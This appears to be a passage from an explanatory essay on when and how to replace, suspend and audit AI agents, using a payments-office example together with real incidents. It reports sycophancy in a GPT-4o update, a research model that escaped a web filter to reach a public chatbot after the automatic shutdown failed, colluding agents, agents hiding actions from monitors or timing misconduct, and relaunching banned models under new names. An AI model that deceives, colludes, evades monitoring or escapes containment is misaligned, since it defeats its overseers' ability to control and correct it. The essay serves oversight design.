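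Regular restarts also require spare capacity. According to *The Bedrock of Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2022), a system can use 3f + 2k + 1 machines to stay available while tolerating f faults and restarting up to k machines at a time. Tolerating one fault during one restart therefore takes six machines instead of four. *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (2008) proposes moving the service to standby machines, so that the time spent cleaning the old ones does not lengthen the window of vulnerability. Similarly, the payments company could test a successor while the old agent is still working.

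### How often an alarm is right

Replacing only agents that seem faulty avoids unnecessary handovers, but it depends on a good alarm. Suppose an operator has 10,000 agents, of which 1% are faulty, and an alarm that catches 80% of the faulty agents but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The alarm would flag 80 faulty agents and 495 sound ones, so only about 14% of the flagged agents would be faulty. Replacing every flagged agent would still leave 20 faulty agents in place.

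The same alarm is more reliable where faults are more common. With the seven-month schedule in the earlier example, about 7% of agents are faulty at any time, and 55% of alarms would be right. False alarms also accumulate when the test is repeated. If a sound agent has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Replacing agents after every alarm would then amount to unplanned rotation, with each sound agent removed after about 20 months on average.

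The operator must also decide how strong the evidence has to be before it replaces an agent. Using the same costs as before, a fault that would otherwise last another m months costs 100m, and a replacement costs 50. Replacement is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is more than 50/(100m), or 1/(2m). If the next scheduled replacement is six months away, a chance of about 8% is enough, so an alarm that is right 14% of the time justifies replacing the agent early. If it is one month away, the chance must exceed 50%. The threshold should be somewhat higher if unplanned handovers cost more than planned ones. They seem to in auditing, where Gipper and colleagues found early partner changes more disruptive than scheduled ones.

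A second test can strengthen the evidence. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag 64 of the 80 faulty agents and about 25 of the 495 sound ones, so 72% of the agents that fail both tests are faulty. The improvement will be smaller if both tests rely on models that make the same mistakes.

Good monitoring reduces the need for scheduled replacement but doesn't remove it, because the schedule limits how long missed faults can last. If monitoring immediately catches four faults in five, the monthly rate of unnoticed faults falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the best interval between replacements rises from seven months to about sixteen.

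### Suspending an agent before replacing it

An operator has options between ignoring an alarm and removing the agent. Idowu and colleagues propose closer scrutiny after a weak warning, an audit and restricted communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when the evidence is strong. An operator could also cut the agent off from shared memory or certain tools, or limit it to low-value work.

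Suppose each investigation costs $2,000 and always reaches the right answer. Investigating all 575 alarms would cost $1.15 million, and replacing the 80 faulty agents would cost another $4 million. Replacing every flagged agent without investigating would cost nearly $29 million.

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a strict rule for pausing training and evaluation runs on suspicion. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Acting on suspicion makes sense here because a pause is easy to reverse. Using the same rule to remove models permanently would be wasteful if only one alarm in seven were right.

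Easy suspension can also be abused. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might file false reports against competitors. In the payments office, an approving agent might avoid an audit by getting the auditor suspended. The company should therefore have a standby auditor ready, and hold large payments until the standby has taken over.

### OpenAI reverses an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o days after releasing it because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

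OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

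OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring a version it had already run at scale was less risky than replacing the faulty one with a new one. A company that rents models cannot always restore an old version, so it should check how long its supplier will keep that version available.

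A seven-month schedule would have been far too slow to deal with this fault. The fault also arrived with a new version instead of developing during use, and the interval formula leaves out faults of this kind. If new versions sometimes bring faults that staff notice and reverse, the company should add the expected damage to the handover cost c, which makes the best interval longer.

### OpenAI pauses its most capable models

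In September 2026, OpenAI stopped many models because of an incident involving one. A research model in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

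OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, the evidence-based argument that the work was safe, depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. The same restrictions applied to other models, so replacing only the model that found the gap would have left the gap open. OpenAI repaired the restrictions, abandoned the affected model and planned a new training run with further alignment improvements.

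Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* that the agents found further flaws, which the company says it fixed. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

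In September the alarm worked but the response failed, so a company that plans to remove agents on suspicion should rehearse the whole procedure, including the shutdown, while nothing is wrong. Scheduled replacements provide some practice, but an orderly handover does not test whether staff can stop an agent in the middle of a task.

### Fixed or random dates

An agent that knows its replacement date could time misconduct for its last days, when there is little time to catch it. Random dates prevent this but can raise costs. If an agent has the same chance of replacement every month, some agents will stay very long by chance. With the earlier numbers, the best average interval would be five months and the monthly cost about 20, compared with 14 for fixed dates.

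Most of that extra cost disappears if the company limits the range of possible dates. Choosing a date at random between five and nine months after each handover raises the monthly cost by only about 1% compared with a fixed seven-month interval. The company could announce the range but not the date. This would keep whatever benefit advance notice brings, since the agent would still know a successor was coming.

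Audits can be much less predictable than handovers because they don't require replacing the agent. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits alongside audits triggered by an alarm, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The company could audit a few randomly chosen invoices every day and replace the agent only twice a year.

### One agent at a time or all together

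Castro and Liskov stagger their restarts so that the service keeps running. The payments office has the same reason to replace its agents one at a time, and staff can then compare each new agent with the ones that stay to see whether it is performing unusually badly. The company could also give the new agent only a tenth of the invoices for the first month. A fault that would cost $100,000 a month across all the invoices would then cost about $10,000. But OpenAI's small user test did not prevent the sycophantic release, so a gradual start helps only if staff measure the right things.

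Staggered replacement is a poor response to suspected collusion, because in Cahyono's experiments collusion often re-formed when he replaced one agent and left the incentive in place. The company should suspend the whole suspected group, including any agent that shares its memory, and replace them all at once with fresh agents. It also needs to change whatever rewarded the collusion, since even two fresh agents can learn to collude.

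The operator can still avoid having untested agents in every post by keeping standby agents that have practised on old invoices but have never exchanged messages with the current agents or read their files. They would cost money while idle, but they would let the operator replace a colluding group without stopping payments. Ideally they would run on a different developer's model, in case the fault is in the current model's weights.

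### Keeping the evidence

A full memory wipe can end collusion, but it also destroys evidence. Before wiping, the company should suspend the agent, remove its permission to edit files, and then copy everything that might explain its behaviour.

Idowu and colleagues recommend logging agents' messages, their actions, and everything they read from or write to memory. The company also needs the instructions, each tool's code, the shared records, the routing rules, and the exact version of the model. If it rents the model, it may have to ask the developer to preserve the weights. With all of these, investigators can replay an episode with one change, such as deleting a message, and see whether the agent still approves the payment.

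Agents should not be able to alter the copies. The company can store them where only investigators have access and record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. The machines in Castro and Liskov's system use such hashes to check one another's data.

Their system also replaces the keys that machines use to prove their identity and rejects messages sent with old ones. Without this step, an attacker who had stolen a machine's keys could impersonate it after its repair. In the payments office, the old agent's passwords and access tokens should stop working when it is replaced, and someone should review any approvals it has queued. Otherwise, a payment scheduled for next month could go through after the company has removed the agent that approved it.

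### Who decides

The person who can quickly suspend an agent should not always decide what happens to it afterwards. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team responsible for an agent's performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion or imposing sanctions. A payments manager judged on speed might set these thresholds too high for an agent that approves payments quickly and too low for one that audits them strictly.

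The company could let any senior employee suspend an agent, but require approval from someone outside the payments office to reinstate or permanently remove it. The approval requirement matters most for the auditing agent, which, like the FBI director, needs protection from easy removal. If the auditor seems faulty, senior staff can still suspend it within minutes, as long as a standby takes over.

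The agents should have no control over the replacement process. Each of Castro and Liskov's machines has a timer that regularly starts a recovery program stored in read-only memory, so an attacker who takes over the machine remotely cannot cancel the recovery. A payments company could run its replacement schedule on a separate system that the agents cannot access. It would also have to protect the alarm, since an agent that can edit the logs can hide the evidence against itself.

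Deciding when to resume is harder, because the people who know most about a repair often want to get back to work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It describes a full safety case as an aspiration. Documentation is more useful if outsiders can check it. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this.

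### When a removed model comes back under a new name

Replacing a model on suspicion is much less effective if the model can return with a clean record. Suppose an invoicing platform bans Model A for approving false invoices, and its operator relaunches it as the barely changed Model A.1. If the platform keeps records by model name, A.1 appears to be a new model. Idowu and colleagues call this the identity persistence problem and note that nobody has settled how much a model must change to count as a new one.

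Whether the operator has changed whatever caused the misconduct matters more than the share of parameters changed. A little extra training can remove a fault or introduce one, while a completely new model may learn the old fault from its predecessor's output. The platform could test A.1 on the cases that Model A got wrong, and on new ones of the same kind in case the operator trained it only on the old ones. The same question applies to OpenAI's fresh training run, even though there was no attempt to hide a record, because a new model trained in a similar way might look for the same kind of gap.

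Platforms could also attach records to something harder to change than a name. Idowu and colleagues suggest requiring operators to disclose how they have modified open models, including any extra training and standing instructions. This would let a platform trace A.1 back to Model A if the operator tells the truth. A record attached to the operator would remain after any change of model, although the operator could escape it by setting up a new company.

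Competition law deals with people as well as companies. Idowu and colleagues describe an Australian case in which two waste firms agreed to raise prices. The court fined both firms and banned their former chief executives from managing companies for five years, so that the executives could not start again under a new name. The equivalent for AI agents would be to hold deployers responsible if they relaunch a model they know is faulty.

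A platform could also make a clean record less valuable by limiting every new agent to invoices below $1,000 for its first three months and applying the same limit to any agent caught breaking the rules. An operator that relaunched a banned model would then get only restricted access, and one that relaunched a restricted model would gain nothing. But honest newcomers would face the limit too. A company that replaced its agents every seven months would have them restricted more than 40% of the time, and one that replaced them every quarter would never have an unrestricted agent. The platform could exempt successors that inherit their predecessors' records, provided they inherit the bad records as well as the good.
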